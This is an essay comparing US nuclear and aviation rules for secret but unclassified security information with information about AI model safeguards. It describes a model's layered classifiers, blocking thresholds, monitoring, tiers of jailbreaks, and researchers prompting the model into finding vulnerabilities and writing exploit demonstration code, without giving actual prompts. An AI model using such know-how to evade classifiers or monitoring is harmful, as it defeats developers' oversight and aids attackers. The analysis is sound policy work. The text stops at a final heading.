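# Do nuclear and aviation secrecy rules fit information about AI safeguards?

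## What is being compared, and the argument against the comparison

United States law keeps some security information secret without classifying it, such as the layout of the alarms at a nuclear power plant and the test data on airport scanners. People who handle this information at work can be fined for passing it on.

Companies that run advanced AI models also know things that could help an attacker, including how they stop people from using a model to break into computers and some of the places where those defences fail. One argument is that rules like the nuclear and aviation ones could not protect this knowledge, because secrets about AI models differ from secrets about power plants in the very respects those rules depend on.

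### Secret but not classified

The United States classifies information at three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, gives access to classified information only to people who have a security clearance and need that particular information, according to the NRC's *Information Security*.

That system suits an agency's own secrets better than an airline's. The people who need to read a plant's security plan or an airline's security programme often work for private companies, as guards, managers or camera installers. Private owners reportedly hold 85% of the country's critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Security-Related Information* (2006). Putting everyone who works on its security through a full clearance would be slow and expensive. Agencies therefore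 use a middle category, sensitive unclassified information. An older Department of Transportation memo describes this as information whose improper disclosure could reasonably be expected to harm government programmes, facilities or the public.

The worry behind the category is that an adversary who knows how a security measure works can plan a way around it. TSA's *Sensitive Security Information* gives this reason for secrecy in transport (TSA is the Transportation Security Administration, which is responsible for airport screening). The border with classified information is not fixed. The NRC can classify the details of a weakness in a plant's physical protection if nothing yet compensates for it and the consequences could be serious enough, even if the plant itself is not a classified facility.

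### Why secrecy needs an exemption

Unclassified information needs a law to keep it secret because US federal records are public by default. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless they fall under one of nine exemptions. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must remove that part and release the rest. A requester who is refused can go to court, where the judge considers the matter afresh and the agency must justify its refusal. So when a power company files its security plan with a federal regulator, the plan becomes a record that anyone can request.

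None of the nine exemptions covers information solely because releasing it would be dangerous. The Supreme Court made this clear in 2011 in *Milner v. Department of the Navy*, which the Department of Justice's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner* explains for federal agencies. A resident of Puget Sound, in Washington State, had asked the Navy for maps and data on the safe distances between stores of explosives at a local base. The Navy refused, saying the maps would threaten the security of the base and the surrounding community. It relied on Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". For thirty years some courts had read those words to cover internal records that might help people get around the law, and two lower courts sided with the Navy.

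The Supreme Court reversed them. It held that Exemption 2, which covers personnel rules, applies only to records about staff, so it did not cover maps of explosives. The justices accepted that the Navy had a strong interest in keeping the maps from the public, and they sent the case back so that a lower court could consider a different exemption, for law enforcement records. If the existing exemptions left a dangerous gap, they said, the government could ask Congress to fill it. Justice Breyer's dissent listed information that the ruling left exposed. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press repeats some of his examples, including blueprints for buildings that store biological agents and security plans for the Supreme Court.

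Congress usually fills such a gap through Exemption 3. It lets an agency withhold records protected by another statute, provided that the statute either requires withholding without leaving the agency a choice, or sets criteria for withholding or specifies the types of material to be withheld. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, but it only permits an agency to withhold that information and does not forbid its release. The Congressional Research Service gives this as the reason for the separate statutes on security information, and adds that some firms hesitated to share such information with the government for fear that it would become public.

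FOIA binds only agencies. An exemption lets the regulator withhold a security plan, but it doesn't stop a contractor from posting the plan online. To stop the contractor, the law has to put a duty on the people who hold the information, wherever they work.

### The nuclear and aviation regimes

Two sets of American rules serve both purposes. Safeguards Information (SGI) is unclassified information on the physical protection of nuclear facilities and material, which the NRC protects under Part 73 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its legal basis is section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, which was enacted in 1980 and refers directly to Exemption 3 (ProPublica, *42 USC 2167*).

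Sensitive Security Information (SSI) is unclassified information about transport security, especially aviation security. TSA protects it under Part 1520 of Title 49. It is also exempt from FOIA, according to TSA's *What is Sensitive Security Information?*, and a person does not need a security clearance to see it.

The nuclear and aviation regimes are both protected-information regimes, which are rules on which unclassified information is secret, who may see it, how holders must keep it and when protection ends. Designation is the official decision that a regime covers a piece of information. Both regimes also apply a need-to-know test, which gives a person specific information only if an authorised job requires it.

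The nuclear and aviation rules differ in strictness. Nuclear Safeguards Information (SGI) is unclassified, but the NRC compares its handling to that of Confidential material, which is classified. In June 2026, the agency proposed loosening the rules for handling SGI electronically, calling its current rules "very restrictive" and inconsistent with the information's unclassified status (NRC, 2026).

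The word "safeguards" can mislead because it has two meanings in nuclear matters, both given in the NRC's glossary entry, *Safeguards*. The International Atomic Energy Agency, in its introduction to the subject, uses the word for the technical checks by which it verifies that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. Those checks are made under treaties between states. The comparison with AI concerns SGI, which is information about guards, fences and alarms.

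### How companies protect a public AI model

AI companies use "safeguard" in yet another sense, for a measure meant to stop people from getting dangerous help from an AI model. They need safeguards because selling a model to the public lets millions of strangers type requests into it, and a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help people who want to exploit those flaws as well as people who want to fix them.

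Claude Fable 5, a model that the American company Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how the measures fit together. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers, none of them perfect alone. Anthropic trains the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, such as a demand for attack code. Classifiers, which are separate and smaller AI systems, read the requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over the request. Anthropic also monitors past use for patterns of misuse. Companies can ban the accounts of people they catch, but this is a cruder measure because a banned user may come back under another name.

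A classifier typically scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the company chooses the threshold, the score at which blocking begins. Anthropic deliberately sets its threshold low enough that the classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this extra range a safety margin, and it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. As a result, programmers with innocent questions get more refusals.

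People still get past a model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model that evade them, for example by wording a request so unusually that the classifier fails to recognise it. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets only answers within the safety margin, which are very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks some specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak, the kind the company fears most, works across a whole class of harmful requests. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it thought making any model fully jailbreak-proof was probably impossible.

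That month, researchers at Amazon found that they could prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government received their report and put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, three days after the models' release. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It classed the jailbreak as minor, though it had an obvious interest in doing so. It still trained a new classifier against the technique, and the government lifted the controls on June 30.

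### What there is to keep secret

"AI safeguard information" is a descriptive term, not a legal category, for non-public facts about how AI safeguards work, how well they performed in tests and where they fail. There are six kinds of these facts, and the Fable 5 episode involves all of them.

| Kind | What it covers | The case of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall design | Which safeguards exist and how they fit together | Anthropic has made the outline public; the finer design would count as safeguard information |
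| Classifier thresholds and training data | The score at which a classifier blocks, and the examples from which it learned | Anthropic explains the safety margin but gives no threshold |
| Test results | How often the safeguards hold, and against which attacks | The new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases |
| Known unfixed weaknesses | Ways past the safeguards that still work | The Amazon technique before the new classifier |
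| Fixed weaknesses | Ways past the safeguards that the company has since closed | The Amazon technique after the new classifier |
| Monitoring methods | Which patterns of use the company looks for, and what leads to a ban | Anthropic mentions looking back for misuse, without the method |

The same fact can move from one category to another over time. Amazon's technique went from an unfixed weakness to a fixed one within weeks, and "fixed" is a matter of degree when a small fraction of attempts still gets some answer from the model.

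Others outside the company also hold some of this information. Amazon's researchers knew of the weakness before the government did. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, tried both the old and the new safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests models and their safeguards. Anthropic has promised to give the US government early access to the safeguards of its most capable new models and to notify it of significant jailbreaks. Once such material is in an agency's files, FOIA applies to it, and the agency faces the same problem the Navy had with its maps.

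Seen this way, the nuclear and aviation rules look like a ready template for AI, with "model" replacing "plant" or "scanner". They already cover information similar to several rows in the table. Test data from security screening equipment count as SSI under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2023), and uncorrected weaknesses in a plant's physical security count as SGI under the regulation that FindLaw reproduces.

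### The argument against the comparison

The objection is that information about AI safeguards resembles protected nuclear and aviation information in subject matter, but not in the conditions that make secrecy work. Each of its three premises joins a claim about protected-information regimes to a claim about AI.

1. Such a regime works only if the secret stays unknown unless someone discloses it. AI safeguard information fails this condition, because outsiders can rediscover it by testing a public model.
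2. Such a regime works only if the secret stays true long enough to be worth guarding. AI safeguard information fails this condition, because models and their safeguards change so quickly.
3. Such a regime works only if an authority can designate the secret, bind its holders and check what lies behind the secrecy. AI safeguard information fails this condition, because its holders are private firms that work across borders with no single regulator over them.

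The conclusion is that regimes like those for SGI and SSI do not fit AI safeguard information.

The first premise depends on the difference between a leak and a rediscovery. In a leak, someone who holds the secret gives it away, and a rule with penalties can deter that person. In a rediscovery, an outsider finds the weakness independently. Anyone with an account can try ten thousand prompts on a chatbot and see which ones the classifier lets through, but a stranger can't test a nuclear plant's defenses this way from home. The Amazon researchers found their technique by prompting the model. If attackers can do the same, a secrecy rule restricts the people who obey it without making attackers any less informed.

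The second point against the comparison is about time. A power plant's walls stay in place for decades, so a drawing of them remains useful to a saboteur. Fable 5 came out on June 9, and by June 30 Anthropic had trained a new classifier for it, so an exact description of the safeguards at launch was partly wrong three weeks later. An official who had spent those weeks deciding whether to designate that description would have ended up protecting partly outdated information.

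Under the third premise, someone has to decide what is secret, and the decision has to bind everyone who holds the information. Someone also has to check what firms keep secret, since a firm allowed to conceal its weaknesses could also conceal poor work. The NRC licenses the plants whose secrets it protects and can inspect them. According to this argument, AI companies have no equivalent agency above them, and their staff, customers and testers are in many countries. The export controls of June 2026 illustrated the difficulty. They required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to the two models, wherever they were. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

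The argument is logically valid. If each condition is necessary, failing one is enough to defeat the comparison, so a defender has to answer all three. But each premise has two parts, and either could be false. The nuclear and aviation rules may never have needed the condition that the argument ascribes to them, or AI safeguard information may meet it, perhaps for only some of the six kinds. Much also depends on what "works" means. A rule that cannot keep a weakness from a determined attacker might still delay one, or might make a company willing to tell the government about the weakness.

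Each premise therefore needs testing on its own, against the text of the rules and against the evidence on AI models.

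## What the nuclear and aviation rules protect, and what they assume

The three conditions in the argument are an interpretation of the nuclear and aviation rules, neither of which lists the conditions under which secrecy works. To check that interpretation, a reader has to look at which facts the rules cover, who has to keep them secret, and when that duty ends.

### Safeguards Information

Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, the 1980 provision behind SGI, requires the NRC to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of information that identifies a licensee's or licence applicant's detailed security measures. A licensee is a company with an NRC licence, for example to run a reactor. The section, as set out in the U.S. Code, limits this power with a harm test. The NRC may use it only where it could reasonably expect disclosure to have a significant adverse effect on public health and safety or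 on national security by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage.

The word "increase" matters for the comparison with AI because disclosing a fact that a saboteur could easily find out anyway does little to make sabotage more likely. The test therefore leaves room for the objection that outsiders already know the secret. Congress was more explicit about this in the next section of the Code, which gives the Secretary of Energy a similar power over unclassified information from nuclear defence programmes. When deciding what to restrict, the Secretary may consider how likely theft or sabotage would be if the information had never been available.

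Congress also limited how the NRC could use its power. The agency must apply the minimum restrictions that safety and security require. For each new regulation or order, it must report to Congress the type of information covered and justify keeping it secret. Courts can review its decisions, and it may not use the section to withhold anything from the responsible committees of Congress. The Act also does not let it keep secret the routes and quantities of shipments of spent reactor fuel and high-level waste.

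The category grew after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at first relied on orders, which it can address to particular licensees without rewriting its regulations. An order of November 2003 took effect immediately and imposed secrecy duties on firms that make or distribute certain items containing radioactive material. Changing the regulation took far longer. According to the NRC's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008), the agency published a proposal in February 2005 and a revised one in October 2006, and the final rule took effect in February 2009. That rule added uncorrected weaknesses in a security system to the definition of SGI.

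In the current Part 73 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 73.21 (*Protection of Safeguards Information*) requires licensees, applicants and any other person who "produces, receives, or acquires" SGI to protect it. Section 73.22 lists what counts as SGI at power reactors and other major sites. The list includes the security plan for the whole site, alarm layouts, patrol routes, lock combinations, and the codes guards use to signal that they are under duress. It also covers the size, weapons and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack, and a document on the characteristics of the attackers a plant must be able to withstand.

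Drawings of the security system and alarm layouts are SGI only where they show features "not easily discernible by members of the public", so a camera on a pole beside a public road is not secret. The phrase occurs only in those two entries. The entry for patrol routes has no such qualification, though someone watching with binoculars for a few weeks could presumably work out part of a route.

While a security defect is uncorrected, the parts of an inspection report or audit that reveal it are Safeguards Information (SGI). After the licensee corrects it, disclosure depends on an assessment. One factor is the effect on other licensees with similar security systems, which may still have the same defect.

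Shipment schedules stop being SGI 10 days after the last shipment in a current series. An attacker has no use for a schedule once the last load has arrived. The NRC can't use the Act to hide routes and quantities, so timing is a large part of what is left to protect about a shipment.

The definition also leaves out some information that may be sensitive. While the NRC was drafting the 2008 rule, one commenter argued that the types and quantities of radioactive material listed on a licence should sometimes count as SGI. The NRC replied that the amounts a licensee may possess generally don't meet the definition, but that it could still withhold them on other grounds if publishing them raised a security concern.

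### Sensitive Security Information

Until 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration decided what counted as SSI. In November of that year, Congress created TSA and gave it that authority, according to *Transportation Security Administration's Processes for Designating and Releasing Sensitive Security Information* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. TSA issued the present rules in May 2004 and has amended them several times since. In August 2026, Part 1520 of the Code of Federal Regulations had the same ten sections as in the 2023 edition.

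SGI is defined by reference to a licensee's security, whereas SSI is information that someone obtained or developed while doing security work, including research. TSA must also have determined that disclosing the information would invade someone's privacy without good reason, reveal trade secrets or other confidential information, or be "detrimental to the security of transportation". The privacy and trade-secret grounds have nothing to do with attackers. The security ground is easier to meet than the nuclear test because TSA does not have to show that the harm would be significant.

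The Code of Federal Regulations then lists sixteen categories of information that are SSI unless TSA provides otherwise in writing, so nobody needs to decide separately about each document. For example, the security programme that federal rules require an airline to write is SSI from the start.

Several aviation categories resemble the nuclear list, such as security plans, vulnerability assessments and the details of security measures. The screening category has no nuclear counterpart. It covers the procedures for screening passengers, bags and cargo, including the criteria for selecting people. It also covers screeners' test scores, performance data from screening equipment and any image on a scanner's monitor. A separate category covers the technical specifications of detection devices and the objects used to test them. This information concerns a system that works in much the same way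 at many airports.

Research results are SSI too, but only if the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Transportation approved, accepted, funded, recommended or directed the research. The entry for vulnerability assessments also requires a link to one of these departments. If an academic bought a second-hand scanner, found that it missed a certain explosive and told neither department, the finding would probably fall outside the wording of both entries. If the academic instead prepared an assessment for one of the departments in support of a federal security programme, the assessment would be SSI and the academic would have a duty to protect it.

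That duty falls on "covered persons", who include airports, airlines, cargo screeners, operators of ticket reservation systems, foreign shipowners who need a security plan, and researchers on government-backed projects. The contractors, trainees, job applicants and former employees of these organisations are also covered. Passengers are not, so a traveller who describes an airport checkpoint in a blog post breaks no duty under Part 1520. The nuclear duty is wider on its face, since a stranger who found a plant's security plan on a train would have "acquired" SGI.

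### Who may see the information, and how they must keep it

The handling rules differ more than the lists do.

| | SGI | SSI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Need to know, an FBI criminal records check, and a background check or other approved proof of trustworthiness | Need to know; TSA may also demand a background check |
| Paper storage | A locked security container with no sign of what is inside | A secure container, such as a locked desk or cabinet, or a locked room |
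| Computers | A stand-alone machine, cut off from any network that unauthorised people can reach | No rule on the type of machine |
| Sending | Two sealed envelopes, or electronic transmission by a method the NRC has approved | No specific rule |
| Marking | The name of the person who made the designation, the date and a warning of civil and criminal sanctions | A standard heading and warning, with no named decision-maker |
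| Penalties | Civil penalties; a wilful violation is a felony, with fines or prison | Civil penalties, and orders to retrieve the information or stop disclosing it |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) exempts some people from the fingerprint check required for access to Safeguards Information (SGI). They include members of Congress who request SGI for oversight, some state and local officials, and certain foreign representatives. The NRC explained in its 2008 rule that checking them could delay inspections, and could slow messages to emergency services when an attack was imminent. The NRC also has a less strictly controlled category, Safeguards Information–Modified Handling, for material whose release would do less harm.

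For aviation, Section 525 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 109–295* (2006) lets parties to civil lawsuits in federal trial courts, and their lawyers, see SSI if they have substantial need of it and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. The judge sets the terms of access, but TSA can still object that access would put the nation at risk. Anyone who misuses the information faces a fine of up to $50,000 per violation. According to GAO, parties sought SSI in nine civil cases in the first year after the law passed.

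The NRC now wants to relax the stand-alone computer rule more than any other SGI requirement. Under its June 2026 proposal, authorised people could view SGI on networked computers through a virtual desktop, where the file stays on a protected server and the user sees only a picture of it. For voice calls, they could use any commercial encryption that meets a federal standard, without the agency's prior approval. The NRC argues that the present rules burden companies designing new reactors, which increasingly plan the security along with the building, and that cybersecurity has improved a great deal since the agency last changed the SGI rules. It also thinks the rules don't fit the attackers it has in mind, who are not foreign states.

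The old text still applies. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on September 1, gave January 12, 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) reports that the NRC finalised its first major change to reactor regulations under that executive order in late October. That was a separate rule on reusing government test data in licence applications.

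### When protection ends

SGI has no general time limit. A document stays in the category until someone decides that its contents no longer meet the criteria. The Code of Federal Regulations reserves this decision for the NRC, someone acting with its approval, or someone who consults the person or organisation that made the original designation. Whoever decides must also make sure that the document doesn't reveal SGI when combined with other, unprotected information. The shipment schedules are an exception, because their protection expires automatically.

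Under a similar general rule in Part 1520, TSA or the Coast Guard, which shares the work for shipping, may determine in writing that information no longer meets the criteria for SSI. When TSA's own inspections find a security violation, the name of the airport, the description of the violation and the regulation at issue are SSI for 12 months after the violation. TSA then releases them, but it never releases the specific gate or other location in the airport. During the 12 months, it may publish an airline's total number of violations, but not an airport's.

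Another time limit, of three years, is easy to miss because it is not in Part 1520 but in section 525 of the 2006 spending law, which also opened SSI to litigants. The House of Representatives had passed a stronger version, which would have made SSI public automatically after three years unless it was part of an active security plan or the Secretary of Homeland Security determined in writing that it had to stay secret. Together, the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Imposes Limits on Sensitive Security Information* (2006) and an earlier note by the Federation show that the White House strongly opposed this version as a threat to an important programme.

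The version that became law applies only when someone requests the information. The Congressional Record (2006) describes it as requiring the release of "certain" three-year-old SSI unless the Secretary gives a rational reason in writing for keeping it secret. Only "certain" information is covered because the law exempts information in a current security plan or directive, as well as current information in a dozen of the SSI categories, including vulnerability assessments, screening information and performance specifications. The drafting is clumsy, but it seems to mean that old information is released once it is also out of date. A three-year-old test result for a scanner still in use could therefore stay secret for as long as the result remains accurate.

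TSA told GAO that, on request, it released all information at least three years old that no longer warranted protection. This makes the three-year rule look even weaker, because TSA could release such information at any age. The rule seems mainly to require TSA to review the information and, if it refuses to release it, to give a written reason. Section 73.22 requires less, since it sets no age at which the NRC must justify keeping SGI secret.

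TSA's SSI office received 490 requests to review records between February 2006 and January 2007. Government bodies made 62% of them, 30% came from the public under FOIA, and the rest arose from litigation. The office aimed to finish each FOIA review within five days, unless the request exceeded 100 pages. The period covers only the first few months of the three-year rule, so the figures can't show how much old information the rule released. They suggest, however, that a small office could review individual documents quickly.

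### A faulty alarm, from report to release

To see how the nuclear rules work, suppose a technician at a nuclear plant finds during a routine test that a motion sensor on the inner fence stops working in heavy rain. The technician writes a two-page report describing the sensor, its location and the fault.

The report is SGI both because it reveals an uncorrected weakness and because it shows where an intrusion detector is. Someone at the plant with the authority to do so designates it as SGI. The first page then carries that person's name, title and employer, the date, and a warning about civil and criminal penalties. Both pages carry the words "Safeguards Information" at top and bottom. The technician typed the report on a computer with no connection to the company network. The computer's removable drive goes into a locked container when the computer is not in use.

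The plant then hires a contractor to replace the sensor. The contractor's engineer needs to know about this sensor but probably not about the patrol routes. Before the engineer can read even these two pages, the FBI has to check the engineer's criminal record, and the plant has to determine that the engineer is trustworthy. The plant also sends a copy to the NRC in two envelopes, the inner one bearing the SGI marking and the outer one showing only the addresses. If a local reporter asks the NRC for the report under FOIA, the agency withholds the protected parts.

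Two months later the new sensor works in the rain. The report is still SGI because nobody has decided otherwise. Now that the weakness is corrected, the NRC and the plant have to consider who else might have it. If six other plants bought the same sensor and haven't replaced it, an attacker who read the published report would know to wait for rain at any of them.

Suppose all six have replaced it by the following spring. The description of the fault can then lose its SGI status, with the NRC's approval. The location probably can't, because a sensor still stands there. The plant has no duty to publish anything, but the NRC can no longer withhold the description in its own copy as SGI. Anyone who no longer needs a copy has to destroy it by burning, shredding or any other method that keeps the public from reconstructing it. Shredded pieces no more than a quarter of an inch wide count as completely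 destroyed if they are thoroughly mixed with pieces of other pages.

The public could learn of a comparable fault at an airport sooner. If a TSA inspector found that an airport had left a door alarm switched off, TSA could release the airport's name and a description of the violation after a year, but would leave out which door it was.

### What the rules take for granted

Almost everything on the nuclear list, including the plans, drawings and analyses, is specific to a site. A map of one plant's alarms is of little use for attacking another plant. The main exception is the provision on corrected weaknesses, which the NRC included because plants can share equipment, so a secret about one plant can also reveal something about the others. Information about AI safeguards normally applies this widely, because the same classifier may screen every customer's use of a model. Airport screening is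 close to this too, since the value of a procedure or a machine's test results to an attacker doesn't depend on a particular building.

Both sets of rules also depend on an agency that knows who the main holders of the information are. A nuclear licensee has to file its security plan with the NRC, and many of the documents on the aviation list exist because federal law requires someone to write them. This gives some support to the third premise, that such a regime needs an authority over the holders. But an official doesn't have to designate each document before the rules protect it. Airlines and airports create SSI by writing documents that fall into the listed categories, and a plant's own staff can mark SGI. So neither regime ordinarily involves the delay that the argument predicts, in which an official takes weeks to consider a description that is already going out of date.

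The premise about time fits the rules less well. The nuclear rules do suit buildings that change slowly, and the rules themselves are slow to amend. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), the agency's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, complained that its security rules had for too long reflected old threats and technologies. But rules that change slowly can still protect short-lived secrets. A shipping timetable may be useful to an attacker for only a few weeks, and the NRC protects it for that time and then stops. An uncorrected defect is SGI even if the repair is due within days. The text sets no minimum life for a secret in either case.

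The two regimes differ most on what outsiders can find out. The phrase "not easily discernible by members of the public" in the nuclear rules is the best evidence in either text for the first premise, because it removes from protection some facts that a stranger can see. But because of the word "easily", a feature that takes effort to discover can still be SGI, so the nuclear rules never required a secret that no outsider could work out.

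Part 1520 has no equivalent phrase. Its screening category covers procedures that millions of passengers go through, many often enough to notice differences between airports. A frequent flyer learns which items have to come out of the bag and roughly what leads to a second search, but not how often the scanner misses a weapon or all the criteria for picking someone out of the queue. The procedures, the criteria and the scanner's test data are all SSI, although passengers can see part of the system in use.

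## Does secrecy help when anyone can test the system?

A frequent flyer might go through airport screening a hundred times in a year, but someone with an account on a public AI model can test its safeguards that many times in an afternoon. According to the first premise, this makes secrecy rules pointless for AI.

The premise is partly right. It holds better for some kinds of secrets than for others, and better for badly defended models than for well-defended ones.

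### The hidden pit and the hidden camera

Soldiers learn that "loose lips sink ships." Programmers have an opposite slogan, "there is no security through obscurity," meaning that a system isn't really safe if its safety depends on nobody knowing how it works. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, argued in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) that both could be good advice because each suits the attacks its users expect.

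Swire's main example is a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. It works very well against a trespasser who has never been there. But a trespasser who jumps clear will walk around the pit next time, and can tell friends where it is or post its location online. After that, the pit no longer protects the house, and the owner would have to fill it in and dig another somewhere else.

How much a hidden defence helps therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and how easily they can share what they learn. Swire reduces these factors to how closely each attack resembles a first attack. In a 2004 article on the same subject, he called this the "uniqueness" of the defence, according to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*.

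An attack on a computer system has usually been preceded by many others. An army that storms a walled city loses soldiers, but a hacker can send thousands of probes to a firewall (a barrier that filters the traffic entering a network) without leaving home. By 2001, the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks on its computers every month, so a trap that worked only ten times would have been little use to it.

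The hidden camera is different because a burglar who walks past it doesn't learn that it is there, so the hundredth burglar knows no more than the first. The camera stays secret through repeated attacks unless the owner reveals it, for instance by publishing the pictures. For this reason, Swire exempted surveillance, including software that detects intruders on a network, from the general case for openness in computer security.

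The rest of the model concerns what happens over time. Software is full of bugs, and openness can improve a defence by letting outsiders learn how a system works and report them. Swire thought this benefit would usually be larger for computers than for military bases. A large program has more hidden faults than a wall, and attackers will find many of them anyway. Much of the expertise is also outside the organisation, and the owners of connected systems need to know what they are connecting to.

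Openness also holds owners to account. If the government kept all information about its computer security secret, the public could not tell whether it was doing the job badly. Swire noted that studies had repeatedly found that agencies classified far too much. Companies have a further motive for secrecy, because they consider whether disclosure would help competitors as well as whether it would hurt security. Swire discussed this motive in a 2006 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises.

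The 2004 version puts these considerations into a grid, based on how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Disclosing military secrets helps attackers and hardly anyone else, while disclosing open-source software mostly helps defenders. Some information, such as a warning that the FBI might pass to the CIA, would help both sides a lot, so it is best to share it only with defenders. An unfixed jailbreak seems to belong in this last group, because publishing it would help attackers but another AI company might need to know about it.

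### Would clearances help?

Swire also considered whether the government should treat information that would help a computer attack as classified, let only people with background checks see it, and punish leaks. He accepted this for a few systems, such as those that can authorise the launch of nuclear missiles, but rejected it as a general approach to civilian computer security.

He gave several reasons. Most of the people and expertise were outside the military, and every small online shop had to look after its own security. The clearance process was already overloaded, so staff might wait months to start work. Hiding weaknesses would make them slower to fix. Other countries also ran the same software with the same flaws, so the system would have to exclude their users or find a way to include them.

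These reasons apply unevenly to AI safeguard information. Aviation's SSI rules require no clearance, so similar rules for AI would avoid much of the delay. Fewer people would also need to know the secret, because a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can install a new classifier there without its customers doing anything. By contrast, Swire imagined Microsoft trying to fix a flaw in its email program, Outlook, while telling only authorised technicians. Microsoft would have to tell thousands of people, perhaps millions, and one of them would reveal the flaw.

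Swire's other worries still apply. Outside researchers find many of the weaknesses in AI safeguards, so a rule that shut them out would do more harm than the same rule would at a nuclear plant. AI systems also still have foreign users.

### Choosing which secrets to rely on

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought Swire had slightly missed the point of the programmers' slogan. In Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, Felten replied that everyone has to depend on some secrets, and that the skill lies in choosing which ones.

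The principle dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a system for encoding military messages should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later said that designers should assume the enemy knows the system. Modern encryption follows this advice, so the method for scrambling a message can be public and only the key, a long random number, has to be secret.

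Felten gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than methods. First, people can use different keys in different places and change them often, so losing one does limited damage, while changing a whole method is hard. Second, anyone can calculate how much work it would take to guess a random key, which nobody can do for a secret method.

The military sometimes has to break this rule. A troopship must cross the ocean by some route, and the navy can only try to keep that route secret. A nuclear plant has a similar problem with its alarm layout, since the alarms have to be somewhere and moving them is expensive. Its rules also protect keys in Felten's sense, such as lock combinations and the codes guards use under duress.

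Few parts of an AI safeguard work well as keys. The company can change a classifier's threshold in minutes, but users can estimate it roughly from what gets through. Retraining a classifier is more like changing the lock, and even then nobody can calculate how many attempts a stranger would need to get past the new classifier. An unfixed jailbreak isn't a key, because nobody chose it and the company may not know about it.

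Hiding the design may still help. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, reviewed what AI researchers could learn from decades of argument about openness in computer security. They concede that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder, since the attacker must first figure out how it works. They object to using secrecy as the main protection, because hiding a flaw doesn't remove it and owners who rely on hiding may feel safer than they are.

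Swire's harshest critic was Dave Aitel, who ran a computer security company. In *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a message to a mailing list for security researchers, Aitel (2004) dismissed the comparison with pits and walls as fluff from someone who had never written an exploit. In a second message, he made the more useful point that researchers normally look for flaws in a program by running a private copy and resetting it after each failure, so the owner of the real target sees nothing. Web applications were one of the few exceptions, because they ran only on their owners' machines.

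Aitel's distinction separates open-weight AI models from hosted ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download the model and test it in private. A hosted model, such as Fable 5, is like Aitel's web applications. Attackers can test it as often as they like, but each test passes through the company's computers, where the company can record it.

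Adam Shostack, another security expert, doubted whether defenders could apply the model. In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog), he pointed out that the model depends on how much attackers learn from each attempt, which is hard for defenders to estimate. If they guess too low, they will assume a secret is safe for weeks when it isn't. They also can't easily see what attackers sell each other in private. Swire agreed that the estimate was often difficult and said surveillance was the one clear case.

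### A plant, a checkpoint and a chatbot

With that warning in mind, Swire's factors give a rough comparison.

| | Nuclear plant | Airport checkpoint | Public AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often can an attacker try? | Very rarely, at the risk of arrest or worse | Often as an ordinary passenger, rarely with a weapon | Thousands of times a day, from almost anywhere |
| What does an attempt teach? | Little about the inside, short of a real attack | The visible procedure, but not how often the scanner misses | Whether that prompt got an answer |
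| Who else can use the lesson? | Mainly someone attacking the same plant | People at many airports | Every user of the model, until the company fixes the weakness |
| Can outsiders improve the defence? | Not much | Somewhat, if they can get hold of a scanner | A great deal |
| Does openness add accountability? | Some, though the NRC already inspects | Some, since TSA both runs the screening and decides what is secret | Probably more, since official checks are fewer |

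In every row, hiding a defence makes more sense for the plant than for the model, and the checkpoint falls somewhere in between. This is the best theoretical support for the first premise.

But the AI column describes safeguards that block a request in front of the user, who therefore notices them. Users may not notice monitoring. Attackers also can't reconstruct the full test results from their own attempts, because they learn how their own prompts fared but not how the safeguard did against everyone else's, or which kinds of attack worry the company most.

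The table also does not distinguish among public models. Anyone can test them, but finding a weakness may take ten minutes in one model and months in another.

### What the testers found

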